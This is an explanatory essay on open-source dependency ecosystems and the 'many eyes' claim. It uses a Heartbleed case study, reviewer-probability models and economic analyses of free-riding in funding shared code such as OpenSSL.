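# Open-source dependency ecosystems where components are reviewed but the whole is not

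## Packages, dependencies and the claim that enough eyes find every bug

Anyone may read, change and pass on the source code of open-source software, which is the text that programmers write and edit. Most programs in use today contain a great deal of open-source code, because developers seldom write a whole program themselves. They take ready-made packages of code from public repositories and add what their own program needs, and those packages depend on others written by other people. Supporters of open source have long argued that openness makes software safer, because if anyone can see a flaw, someone will report it. But Heartbleed (2014), Log4Shell (2021) and the xz utils backdoor (2024) each went unnoticed for a time in software that much of the internet relied on.

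### How a program is assembled

Suppose a tennis club asks a developer for a program, Courtbook, through which members can reserve courts. The developer writes 600 lines of code about courts, members and opening hours. Packages do the rest. A package is a unit of reusable code that its makers publish under a name and version number for other programs to include, and developers download packages from a registry, a public store such as npm for the JavaScript language, PyPI for Python or Maven Central for Java. Courtbook uses three: pageserver, tablestore and mailpost. These are its direct dependencies, the packages that it needs in order to work and that the developer picked. They have needs of their own (all the names are invented):

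| Package | What it does | Packages it needs |
|---|---|---|
| pageserver | answers requests from web browsers | urlsplit, squeeze |
| tablestore | saves bookings in a database | squeeze |
| mailpost | sends confirmations by e-mail | lockbox, textfill |
| urlsplit | takes web addresses apart | none |
| squeeze | compresses data | none |
| lockbox | encrypts connections | bignum |
| textfill | fills names and dates into standard letters | none |
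| bignum | does arithmetic on very large numbers | none |

An installation tool downloads the three packages on the developer's list, looks up their dependencies, and repeats this for each new package until nothing is missing. Courtbook ends up with eight packages. Five are transitive dependencies, or dependencies of dependencies, which the developer did not choose directly and may never have heard of. Dependency lists often accept a range of versions, so installing the same three packages next month can bring in different code.

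Anyone may read all of this, but people see much less of it in their ordinary work. Courtbook's author knows the 600 lines and could read the eight packages, but the job doesn't require it. The maintainers of textfill, who have the authority to accept changes to that project and publish its releases, read the changes that contributors send them. When someone other than the author reads a change, this is called code review. The maintainers' review usually covers only textfill, and they do not know that Courtbook exists.

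A distribution is an organisation, such as Debian or Fedora, that collects thousands of projects, adapts them and ships them as one operating system. Its members see whether a project builds and runs alongside the others, but a developer who takes a package straight from a registry bypasses this check. Users see web pages and will complain if a booking vanishes. Much of the testing comes late. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, notes that many people and organisations do not test code for the Linux operating system until a distribution has included it.

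Reviewers also tend to stop at the edge of their own project. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 developers for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, and eight named outside packages as an obstacle to checking for security, because that code is often absent from what they maintain. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010) argue in *The Mathematics of Obscurity* that a defender who reaches a call to an outside package usually assumes it behaves as documented, while an attacker who feeds odd inputs to the finished program tests the outside packages along with everything else. So a small team defends a widely used package with little help from the projects that use it.

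### Raymond's argument

The programmer Eric S. Raymond made the best-known case for public scrutiny in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which compares two ways of building software. In the cathedral style, a few experts work in seclusion and publish rarely. In the bazaar style, which Raymond saw in Linux, everybody gets every version early, bugs included. Linus Torvalds began Linux in 1991 and in the early days sometimes released more than one version of its core, the kernel, in a day.

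Raymond states the many-eyes claim in two versions in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. The formal version is that with a big enough group of testers and fellow developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". The short version, which he named Linus's Law, is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." "Eyeballs" suggests people reading code, but the formal version does not mention reading and concerns people who run the program, report what goes wrong and repair it. Microsoft, whose products competed with Linux, made this point on its security blog in 2006 and added that nothing in the formal version limits it to open source.

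Raymond argues that more people help because "Debugging is parallelizable". Ten people writing one program must keep agreeing about how its parts fit together, whereas ten people looking for bugs need only report to whoever coordinates the project. Each of them uses the program differently and brings different tools and habits. Raymond concedes that adding people does not make a hard bug simpler, but it improves the odds that one of them will find it easy. Contributors also select themselves. They cared enough to use the software, learned how it works, looked for a solution to a problem they had met and produced a plausible fix. Raymond compares this to the Delphi effect, in which the average opinion of many observers is more reliable than that of one picked at random. The comparison is loose, because averaging works by cancelling out errors, while finding a bug requires only one person to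 succeed.

Raymond first wrote that every problem would be "transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and said that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Language models may now make finding bugs easier than fixing them, and Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) already says the real difficulty is reporting and coordinating the finds.

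Raymond's evidence was Linux's survival. If the claim were false, he argued, a system that complex, worked on by so many people, should at some point have collapsed under "bad interactions" and undiscovered deep bugs. Instead, Linux machines ran for months or years without a break. Raymond therefore counted interactions between parts among the dangers that many eyes were supposed to remove. His argument has some force for bugs that make a system crash, but much less for vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can use. A vulnerability may cause no trouble until somebody sends an input that ordinary users never send, so a system can run for years with many of them.

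The mechanism has the same gap. Raymond (2002), in a later version of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, describes a tester who sees a symptom and traces it back through the code. A complex bug has several paths from symptom to cause, some short and some very long, and nobody can tell from the symptom which are short. Many people trying paths at once will probably find an easy one sooner than a few experts trying them in turn. But if a flaw has no symptoms, nobody has anything to trace.

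Raymond also explains how hundreds of people can work on one project without getting in each other's way. A typical project has a core of one to three developers and a much larger group of testers and occasional contributors. The engineer Fred Brooks had warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, since N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, and bugs cluster where code by different people meets. Raymond's larger group avoids most of this problem because its members hardly interact, and every report and change passes through the core. Courtbook's eight packages may each have a separate core, but Courtbook as a whole has none, and the only person responsible for it is a developer who knows 600 lines of its code.

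### A model of independent readers

The reasoning about numbers fits in one formula. Suppose that a program contains a flaw, that n people read the code independently, and that each has the same probability p of finding it. One reader misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Härtig and colleagues use this expression to explain why extra defenders bring diminishing returns.

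| Chance that one reader finds the flaw | 2 readers | 30 readers | 300 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 19% | 96% | almost 100% |

At p = 0.01, two readers make almost no difference to the chance of discovery, but 300 raise it to 95%. Another 300 would raise it only to 99.8%.

Data from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws, give the idea some support. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 such programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* Each researcher found a limited number of bugs in a given programme, but programmes with more researchers found more in total. The total grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so programmes with twice as many researchers found slightly more than twice as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues take this to mean that each newcomer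 brings a different mix of skills and mindset. Programmes with many easy bugs will also attract more researchers, which could explain some of the effect.

The formula depends heavily on independence. If half of all flaws are of a kind that nobody in the crowd has learned to see, even a million readers will find only the other half. More generally, if a share c of flaws is invisible to everyone, the chance of discovery cannot exceed 1 − c, however large n is.

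Härtig and colleagues turn the model into a race to find flaws first, in which each attacker and defender checks one random spot per turn and attackers win ties. Their imaginary open-source project has a million lines of code, 15 vulnerabilities and 500 attackers, and each person has a 0.005% chance per turn of finding a given flaw. With 20,000 defenders, the chance that they find all 15 first is 55%, and adding more defenders never raises it above 69%. That ceiling comes entirely from the rule about ties, and the figure of 500 attackers is a guess, so the percentages are only illustrative. The model does account for hostile readers of public code, which Raymond's essay leaves aside.

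### Four conditions

Many eyes can protect a program like Courtbook only if somebody reads the code, that person can recognise the flaw, the code they read is the code that runs, and reviewing the parts covers how they interact. The first condition determines n, the number of readers. The others affect p, each reader's chance of finding the flaw. A reader who lacks the knowledge, reads the wrong code or sees only one side of an interaction has a p close to zero, and adding more readers in the same position will not help.

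As Microsoft put it in the same post, the ability to inspect code does not confirm that anyone inspects it. The number of users is a poor guide to the number of reviewers, because a package can have millions of users and only two people who read its changes. The usual example is Heartbleed, a missing length check in a very widely used package. Attention also shifts between projects. In the bug bounty data of Maillart and colleagues, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with roughly one fewer report at each existing programme. Nor can we tell how many people are looking at a package from its number of known flaws. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) cites studies in which popular open-source packages often have more reported vulnerabilities, which could reflect more scrutiny or worse code.

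*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) measured how often reviewers recognize vulnerabilities. In it, 150 people, most of them working software engineers, reviewed a code change with two planted vulnerabilities. One put sensitive data into an error message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, a scrambling method long known to be breakable. Of the 33 reviewers who got no special instruction, one (3%) found the leaking message and seven (21%) found the MD5 flaw. Of the 41 told to look for security issues, 46% found the leaking message and 61% found the MD5 flaw. Adding a security checklist brought no further gain.

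By the formula, at these rates it would take about 98 uninstructed readers to have a 95% chance of catching the leaking message, but only five who know what kind of thing to look for. A short change in an experiment is easier to read closely than a large working program, so p may well be lower in ordinary review. Most reviewers also do not start with security in mind. When Braz and Bacchelli asked their 182 developers what they look for in a review, only nine mentioned security unprompted. Once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

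The program that runs can also differ from the source code that people read. Users commonly download a release artefact, a file that a maintainer has prepared for running or building the software, and its contents need not match the public source code. The xz utils backdoor depended on that difference. Even when the source matches, the compiler that translates it into machine code can introduce flaws. Härtig and colleagues leave these flaws out of their model as extremely rare. That is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who wants to avoid scrutiny has good reason to work where readers do not look.

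Interactions between parts of the code are the hardest thing for reviewers to cover. Developers told Braz and Bacchelli that they struggle to spot the ones that could affect security, and that some vulnerabilities appear only when the program runs. Log4Shell arose from features that each worked as documented. The difficulty grows when the parts have different owners. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that modern programs belong to systems spread over several organisations that do not share their code, so nobody can fully verify the whole.

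Courtbook and its eight packages make nine pieces and 36 possible pairs, but a bug can depend on three pieces together. Suppose textfill has a documented feature that lets a placeholder in a letter name a file, whose contents textfill then inserts. This is useful for adding standard signatures. Mailpost runs every message through textfill before sending it, and Courtbook writes the member's name into the greeting before passing the letter to mailpost. If a stranger registers under a name that is a placeholder for the server's password file, the confirmation e-mail will contain the passwords. A reviewer of textfill could read every line and correctly report that the code does what its documentation describes, and so could a reviewer of mailpost.

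## Heartbleed, the missing length check in OpenSSL

Heartbleed was a bug in one short function of OpenSSL, a free library that programs use to encrypt their connections. It did not depend on an interaction between packages, and a few lines of code fixed it. Browsers and websites whose addresses begin with "https" exchange messages under a set of rules called Transport Layer Security (TLS), and in 2014 OpenSSL often implemented these rules on at least one side. The popular web servers Apache and Nginx used it, as did many mail servers, printers and firewalls. In the tennis club's program, OpenSSL would correspond to lockbox, the encryption package that Courtbook's developer never chose.

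### One request, byte by byte

A heartbeat is a short message that one computer sends over an open connection to check that the other is still there. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) sets the standard for it. Each message has one byte for its type, two bytes that state the length of the payload, the payload, which may be anything, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver must send back an exact copy of the payload. If the stated length is too large, the receiver must discard the message without answering.

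OpenSSL's code did not apply that last rule. Suppose an attacker sends this request of six bytes:

| Position | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| byte 1 | 1 | this is a heartbeat request |
| bytes 2 and 3 | 16,384 | stated length of the payload |
| bytes 4 to 6 | cat | the payload |

The attacker has left out the padding, which the faulty code did not check for either. *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis* (Miller, Kupsch and colleagues, 2016) describes what happens next. The code finds the message in the memory that holds incoming data, reads the stated length and notes where the payload begins. It reserves 1 + 2 + 16,384 + 16 = 16,403 bytes for the reply and fills in the type and the length. Then it copies 16,384 bytes into the reply, starting at the "c" of "cat". Three of those bytes came with the request, and the other 16,381 are whatever lies next in the server's memory.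 The server sends them all to the attacker.

The block of memory for incoming data is about 16 KB and OpenSSL reuses such blocks, so many of those bytes may be left over from earlier messages and could include somebody's password. A larger claimed length also reads memory beyond the block. The two-byte length field can state at most 65,535, which limits one reply to about 64 KB, but the attacker can repeat the request. A malicious server could also read the memory of a client that connected to it. The worst loss was a site's private key, which the site uses to prove its identity, because a thief could use it to impersonate the site. The internet company Cloudflare challenged the public to extract the key from a test server, and two people succeeded, according to The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014).

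*Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014) added the fix to OpenSSL, which Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller had prepared. With the fix, OpenSSL checks the message's length twice before doing anything else with it. It first discards any message shorter than the legal minimum of 19 bytes (1 + 2 + 16). It then adds 19 to the stated payload length and discards the message if the sum exceeds the number of bytes that arrived. The six-byte request fails the first check. With proper padding it would be 22 bytes long and would fail the second, because its stated payload length plus 19 is 16,403.

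### A review that took place

Robin Seggelmann wrote the heartbeat code and had co-written the standard with two others, so he knew the rule that his code left out. OpenSSL's record of the change, Henson (2011), *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats*, is dated 31 December 2011 and lists one reviewer, "steve", who was Stephen Henson, a member of the project's core team. In *Heartbleed developer talks about the error in OpenSSL programm*, a statement that his later employer Deutsche Telekom published, Seggelmann said that he had failed to check whether the length was realistic and that the reviewer had not noticed either.

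On 27 February 2012, before any official release contained the heartbeat feature, OpenSSL accepted another change to it from Seggelmann, which Henson (2012) recorded as *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support*. The length check was still missing afterwards. Version 1.0.1 came out on 14 March 2012 with heartbeats enabled by default. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw on 7 April 2014, 754 days later.

The standard had expert readers too, and its acknowledgments list nine people who commented on it, including Adam Langley, who later helped write the fix. But the text they commented on contained the right rule. The Register suggested that perhaps only Seggelmann and Henson had studied the faulty code before other software makers adopted it. Nobody can confirm that number, since people who read code and notice nothing usually leave no record.

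*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues), the main study of the bug's effects, says a code review would probably have uncovered it. That seems too confident, because a competent reviewer had read the change and approved it. With only one reviewer, the chance of finding a bug is that person's chance of noticing it.

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These were of three types: cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in another visitor's browser; cross-site request forgery, which makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor didn't intend; and SQL injection, which inserts an attacker's commands into a database query. None of the 30 found all seven, which suggests how unreliable a single reviewer can be. More experienced developers were not necessarily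 more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a project that favours reviewers who report the most flaws will spend more time checking false reports.

Those developers had an easier job than anyone reading OpenSSL, which had 429,699 lines of code, because they were doing a security review of a small program. But web flaws differ from memory errors in C, the language of most of OpenSSL, and the result doesn't measure Henson's chance of seeing the missing check.

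### Why the tools of 2014 missed it

Nobody expects people to find every such error by eye. But many tools checked for reads past the end of a block of memory, a familiar kind of mistake, and people routinely ran tools on OpenSSL. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, therefore asks why none of them detected the flaw.

Static analysers examine source code without running it. To find flaws like this, they trace data that outsiders can supply to operations where it could do harm. Lippert's *Heartbleed and static analysis* compares this to red paint. Data from an untrusted source is red, everything it touches turns red, and the tool should raise an alarm if red data reaches a sensitive operation. In Heartbleed, the stated length should have been red, and the sensitive operation was the copying.

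*Heartbleed 101* (Carvalho, DeMott and colleagues, 2014) summarises four reasons why the tools lost track of the data, given by Barton Miller and James Kupsch, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin. First, C programs refer to data through pointers, which hold an address in memory but not the size of what is stored there, and OpenSSL followed one pointer to another before it reached the message. Second, OpenSSL kept and reused blocks of memory, so there was no direct path from the reservation of a block to its misuse. Third, the message filled only part of its block, so a tool that knew the size of the block still did not know where the message ended. Finally, OpenSSL decrypts an incoming message, decompresses it and verifies that nobody has altered it on the way. These steps look much like a safety check to an analyser, which may then stop treating the data as untrusted, but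 they only establish that the message arrived as the attacker wrote it.

A stricter tool would have raised more false alarms or taken too long. The company Coverity scanned open-source projects, including OpenSSL, for free. Coverity's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis* reports that after the disclosure its engineers tried different analyser settings without success, and had trouble following the code even by hand. Then they noticed that the code byte-swapped the length, reversing the order of its bytes, which programs mostly do to data from a network. Once they set the analyser to treat byte-swapped data as untrusted, it found Heartbleed. Another company, GrammaTech, had a method for tracing data from the network, but it was too slow for normal use. It worked when GrammaTech turned it on for the right section of code. Wheeler doesn't count this as a success, since someone who already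 knows where the problem is doesn't need a tool to find it.

Wheeler found one exception, the free analyser CQual++. Someone at a government laboratory reported after the disclosure that it detected the bug in its ordinary configuration, but also called the tool "a bit difficult to run and interpret". Carvalho and colleagues recommend using several analysers, so that one may catch what another misses. Most combinations would have missed Heartbleed, because the leading products shared a blind spot. Flaws in a shared blind spot make up the share c in the model of independent readers.

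Wheeler argues that testing missed Heartbleed because most developers test what should happen when the input is correct, since that is what users complain about. Tests in which two programs exchange messages have the same weakness, because both programs try to follow the standard and send correct lengths. Measuring how much of the code the tests ran would not have helped either, because it reveals only existing lines that no test has run, and Heartbleed was caused by a missing check.

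Fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs, produces wrong lengths, but most fuzzers of the time detected only crashes. Writing past the end of a memory block often causes a crash, but reading past it usually does not, so the server would have returned the stolen bytes and kept running. AddressSanitizer, a free tool available since 2012, turns such reads into crashes, and a fuzzer using it later found Heartbleed again within hours. A single test with a stated length larger than the payload would have been enough to reveal the bug. OpenSSL got a test for it only after the disclosure. Mike Bland dated the test 12 April 2014, and Laurie (2014) added it in *Merge branch 'mbland-heartbeat-test-1.0.2' into OpenSSL_1_0_2-stable*.

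Users had no more evidence of the bug than the fuzzers did. Lippert points out that it leaked data without leaving even a log entry to inspect. Raymond's testers therefore had no symptom to trace for two years.

### Two discoveries in twelve days

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the bug on 21 March 2014 while reviewing OpenSSL's source code. Google patched its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April three engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently with a new extension to their fuzzing tool, Defensics. They informed Finland's national cyber security centre, which told the OpenSSL team on 7 April. Now knowing that two groups had found the bug separately, the team released the fixed version that day.

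If each group had been equally likely to find the bug on any day since the release, the chance of their finding it within twelve days of each other would be only about 3%. Codenomicon's new extension explains when it found the bug. Encryption code may also have been getting more attention that spring, which would make the two searches less independent than they look.

Cloudflare knew about Heartbleed a week before its public disclosure. Some distributions, including Debian and Red Hat, had less than 24 hours' notice, and Ubuntu had none.

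### Damage and repair

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable. They could not measure the share directly because their first scan came two days after the disclosure. In that scan, 60% of these sites still supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran a server program that used OpenSSL's faulty code. If all of them had been vulnerable until they installed the new version, the initial share was about 55%. The lower estimate comes from a survey done before the disclosure. In that survey, 32.6% of sites supported newer versions of TLS that had been added to OpenSSL together with heartbeats, and 72.7% of those ran an affected server program, which amounts to 23.7% of the sites surveyed.

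The most popular sites patched quickly. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and none were after 48. Among all HTTPS sites in the top million, 11% remained vulnerable after two days and 3% almost two months later.

A site whose private key might have leaked needed a new key and a new certificate, the document that ties the key to the site's name, because updating OpenSSL did not make a stolen key safe. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable machines were patched in that time. Of the sites that did replace them, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection if that key had been stolen.

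Many owners did not know where they were running OpenSSL. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of affected devices and software packages, from security cameras to a till system for pizza shops. Three weeks after the disclosure, they began e-mailing the operators of machines that were still vulnerable, starting with half and contacting the rest nine days later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had started to repair their machines, compared with 26.8% of the second group, which had not yet been contacted. All 17 operators who answered a short survey had already known about Heartbleed. They usually explained that they did not control the vulnerable machines or that their own scans had missed them.

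Whether anyone exploited the bug before its disclosure in April 2014 is uncertain. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from four networks and found no attempt until 21 and a half hours after the disclosure. The recordings covered early 2014 well, but for 2012 and 2013 they covered only two months each year, at one laboratory. A wide search for vulnerable servers in those periods is therefore unlikely, but someone could have attacked a few chosen targets elsewhere. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had used the bug. The government denied that the agency had known of it, and Schneier (2014), in *More on Heartbleed*, judged the denial free of word games.

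### What openness contributed

Two days after the disclosure, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin disputed the idea that open-source software is inherently more secure. "What matters is that people really look", he wrote in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), by which he meant with automated tools as well as their eyes. He added that the people who design, write and review such code need to know how to build secure systems, which most programmers have never learned.

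Seggelmann drew a more favourable lesson. According to TechSpot's *German programmer who inadvertently introduced the Heartbleed bug admits oversight*, he told The Guardian that the discovery showed the power of open source. The Daily Beast quotes his reason, that "anyone can review the code in the first place". Mehta's discovery supports him, because Google's team could read OpenSSL without asking permission and could offer a fix along with the report. Codenomicon's discovery supports him less, because a fuzzer needs only a running program and can test a closed product in the same way.

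The two positions overlap, since Seggelmann also complained in the Deutsche Telekom statement that OpenSSL had plenty of users but very few people actively involved, which is much the same as Bellovin's point. Openness let an outsider find the bug, but only after two years. A single case cannot show whether the bug would have lasted longer in a closed library.

Once people knew what to look for, they found more bugs, as the instructed reviewers did in Braz and colleagues' experiment. Within days, Frank Li reported that GnuTLS, a rival library, also checked heartbeat lengths incorrectly. Attackers could not exploit the error, according to the title of Dettman's reply, *Incorrect SSL heartbeat bounds checking (not exploitable)* (2014).

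More people reading the same function might still not have asked why websites had heartbeats at all. The feature was mainly for DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that can lose messages, and Durumeric and colleagues note that ordinary websites had no need of it. Yet OpenSSL enabled it by default, and turning it off meant rebuilding the library with a special option. Henson was responsible for reviewing Seggelmann's change, but nobody in particular was responsible for deciding whether a bank's website should run it. In 2015, when someone asked on the project's mailing list whether heartbeats had any valid use, the OpenSSL developer Rich Salz replied that he could not see one for TLS (*Patch fixing some heartbeat issues (vs latest git master)*). OpenSSL later removed them from TLS in a change that Salz titled *Remove TLS heartbeat, disable DTLS heartbeat*.

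## Who paid for OpenSSL, and why its users left the work to others

Stephen Henson, who approved the heartbeat code, was the only member of the OpenSSL team without another full-time job. Banks, phone makers and governments relied on the library, but very few of them paid for its upkeep. Economists call such shared code a public good and have a standard explanation for why its users leave the work to others. We can test that explanation against OpenSSL's finances before and after Heartbleed.

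### From donations to support contracts

Steve Marquess raised money for the project through the OpenSSL Software Foundation. In *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, an April 2014 blog post, he reported that the foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. The FreeBSD developer Kamp estimated in *Quality Software Costs Money* that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time. At the foundation's own rate of $250 an hour, it would have bought eight. In the week after Heartbleed was disclosed, roughly 200 people donated a total of about $9,000, mostly in amounts of $5 or $10. Marquess wanted at least six full-time developers, and donations on that scale could not pay for them.

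Most of the income came from contracts. Annual support started at $20,000, according to Millman's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Customers also paid for new features and for versions that met FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption software. Nearly all these contracts specified what the team had to deliver, so they did not pay for code review or release management. Marquess suspected that the FIPS work made the library worse, because it distorted the code and used up scarce time.

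OpenSSL was as short of people as it was of money. The foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on, and a sudden gift would not have produced another programmer who understood the code. Accounts of the staff in 2014 differ slightly. Marquess counts one full-time member, while Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, counts none. Ericson, in *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, puts the number at "1 1/2 maintainers". The difference probably depends on how each source counts Henson, who had no employer and lived on contract work.

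Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Nineteen companies initially committed almost $4 million, according to OpenForum Europe. ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) describes a three-year programme that would pay for developers' time, security audits and testing equipment. Kerner's *Linus’ Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) reports that the Linux Foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, later said of flaws like Heartbleed that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

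In a 2023 account of its finances, OpenSSL says the initiative paid for two people for three years and for an audit. The team knew this money would run out. It tried selling specific features, but the income was unreliable, and sponsorship varied too much from year to year for the project to hire anyone. Since 2020 the project has relied mainly on support contracts. Customers pay for technical help, for fixes to old versions that the project has otherwise stopped maintaining, or for the right to put their own brand on its FIPS certificate.

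| Time | Main source of money | People it supported |
|---|---|---|
| early 2014 | contract work | one developer without another job |
| end of 2014 | Core Infrastructure Initiative and donations | four full-time developers |
| 2023 | just over 70 support contracts | eight full-time consultants |
| 2025 | support contracts | 21 staff |

The last row covers only the OpenSSL Corporation, the project's commercial arm. OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reports that 86% of customers renewed and that it nearly broke even in 2025. A separate non-profit, the OpenSSL Foundation, still seeks donations. OpenSSL Foundation (2024) thanks Bloomberg, its highest-level sponsor, and six smaller sponsors. SPI (2025), a resolution by the charity Software in the Public Interest, offers to accept donations and hold funds for OpenSSL.

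Support contracts raised more money than appeals did because a company that doesn't pay for support doesn't get it. The library remains free to everyone, and a customer who pays for fixes to an obsolete version also helps pay the people who maintain the current one. But Valsorda, in *I'm Now a Full-Time Professional Open Source Maintainer*, objects that support takes a lot of time away from maintenance. He instead charges six companies an annual fee for keeping the projects in good order and giving the companies access to a maintainer. Yodaiken, whose company FSMLabs began giving away code and selling consulting in 1999, says the company could not make that model work.

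### Why each user waits for another

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Reviewed code is a public good. Suppose an audit of lockbox, Courtbook's encryption package, would cost $50,000 and be worth $1,000 to each of its 10,000 users. The audit would be worth $10 million to them in total, but any user who paid for it alone would lose $49,000. So each user has a reason to free-ride, which means benefiting while leaving others to pay.

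*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source code from scratch would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses the code had to write its own copy, the total would be about $8.8 trillion. Many companies would buy a product or do without before paying that replacement cost, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the cost of writing the code once.

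How much people free-ride depends on how their efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases and compares them to the defences of a city:

| Case | The defences | Who sets the level of security |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | one wall, as strong as the builders' work added together | the person who gains most relative to cost |
| Weakest link | a wall of uneven height, which fails at its lowest point | the person who gains least relative to cost |
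| Best shot | several walls, of which only the highest matters | the person who gains most relative to cost |

Take total effort. Let x be everybody's effort added together and P(x) the probability that the system holds. A user who values a working system at v and pays c for each unit of effort will go on until another unit is no longer worth its cost, which happens when

v × P′(x) = c

where P′(x) is the gain in probability from a little more effort. The user with the highest ratio of v to c wants the most effort and supplies all of it, and everyone else free-rides. If n identical users acted for their common good, they would continue until n × v × P′(x) = c. For a numerical example, let the probability of failure be e^(−x) and let v be ten times c. Self-interested users stop when the risk of failure is 10%, whether there are two of them or a thousand. A thousand users who took each other's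 benefits into account would reduce it to 0.01%.

Looking for a flaw in one package is closest to best shot, because only one reader needs to find it. It becomes more like total effort when readers divide up a large body of code. Varian predicts the same free-riding in both cases. A finished program is more like the weakest link, because careful review of lockbox will not protect Courtbook's passwords if textfill leaks them. Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of contributors grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort burdensome. Those contributors share an interest in the same system, whereas textfill's maintainers decide how much care is enough without thinking of Courtbook.

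Varian also considers legal remedies. Where reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, he argues that a court should fine whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply. In the weakest-link case, it should set a standard of care and fine only those who fell below it. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, so volunteer maintainers rarely face either penalty, though few people would volunteer if they did.

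### The volunteer's dilemma

Users in Varian's model know what the others are doing. The volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, covers the case where they have to guess. Each of n users gains b if anyone audits a package, and auditing costs c. Because c is less than b, the audit is worth doing, but each user would prefer that someone else do it.

If the users are all alike and cannot coordinate, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to audit with the same probability q. At that probability, auditing and waiting must be equally attractive, or everyone would switch to the better choice. A user who audits gets b − c for certain. A user who waits gets b unless all n − 1 others wait too, so that choice is worth b × (1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)). Setting the two equal gives

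(1 − q)^(n−1) = c/b

and the probability that all n users wait is therefore

(1 − q)^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The results below are for an audit that costs a tenth of what it is worth to one user. The last column comes from the model of independent readers, where each reader has a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

| Users | Chance that a given user audits | Chance that nobody audits | Chance that all independent readers miss the flaw |
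|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | almost 10% | 0.004% |

In the model of independent readers, people look just as hard however many others are looking, so every extra reader helps. In the volunteer's dilemma, each user does less as the number of users grows. Going from two users to a thousand raises the expected number of auditors only from 1.8 to 2.3, and it increases the risk that nobody audits. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) similarly concludes that when organisations assign several people to the same task, free-riding can make a system with more backup less reliable.

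Still, a 90% chance that somebody audits hardly explains a flaw that survived for two years. The flaw is more likely to survive if audits can fail. If an audit finds it with probability s, the same reasoning shows that, with many users, the chance that nobody finds it approaches c/(s × b). If audits succeed half the time, that chance is 20%. If they succeed one time in ten, an audit is worth no more than it costs, even to a user who is sure that nobody else will do one. For most of OpenSSL's users, such as a tennis club, c was probably larger than b even if an audit was certain to succeed.

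Google had a great deal to lose and already employed specialists, so Neel Mehta's discovery fits Varian's prediction that the user with the most to gain relative to cost does the work. But free-riding cannot fully explain why others missed the bug. Schneier writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that no one took the time to review the code after its release. Marquess disagrees, saying that many security researchers had gone over OpenSSL closely and that finding this bug would have made any of them famous. If so, some people had a reason to look and still missed it.

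### What bystanders have in common with users

Psychologists found a similar pattern in emergencies. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. They then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of the students who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility.

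These figures are close to what the volunteer's dilemma predicts. If two people each have a 62% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. For five people at 31% each, it is about 84%. The victim would have been no safer with five listeners than with one.

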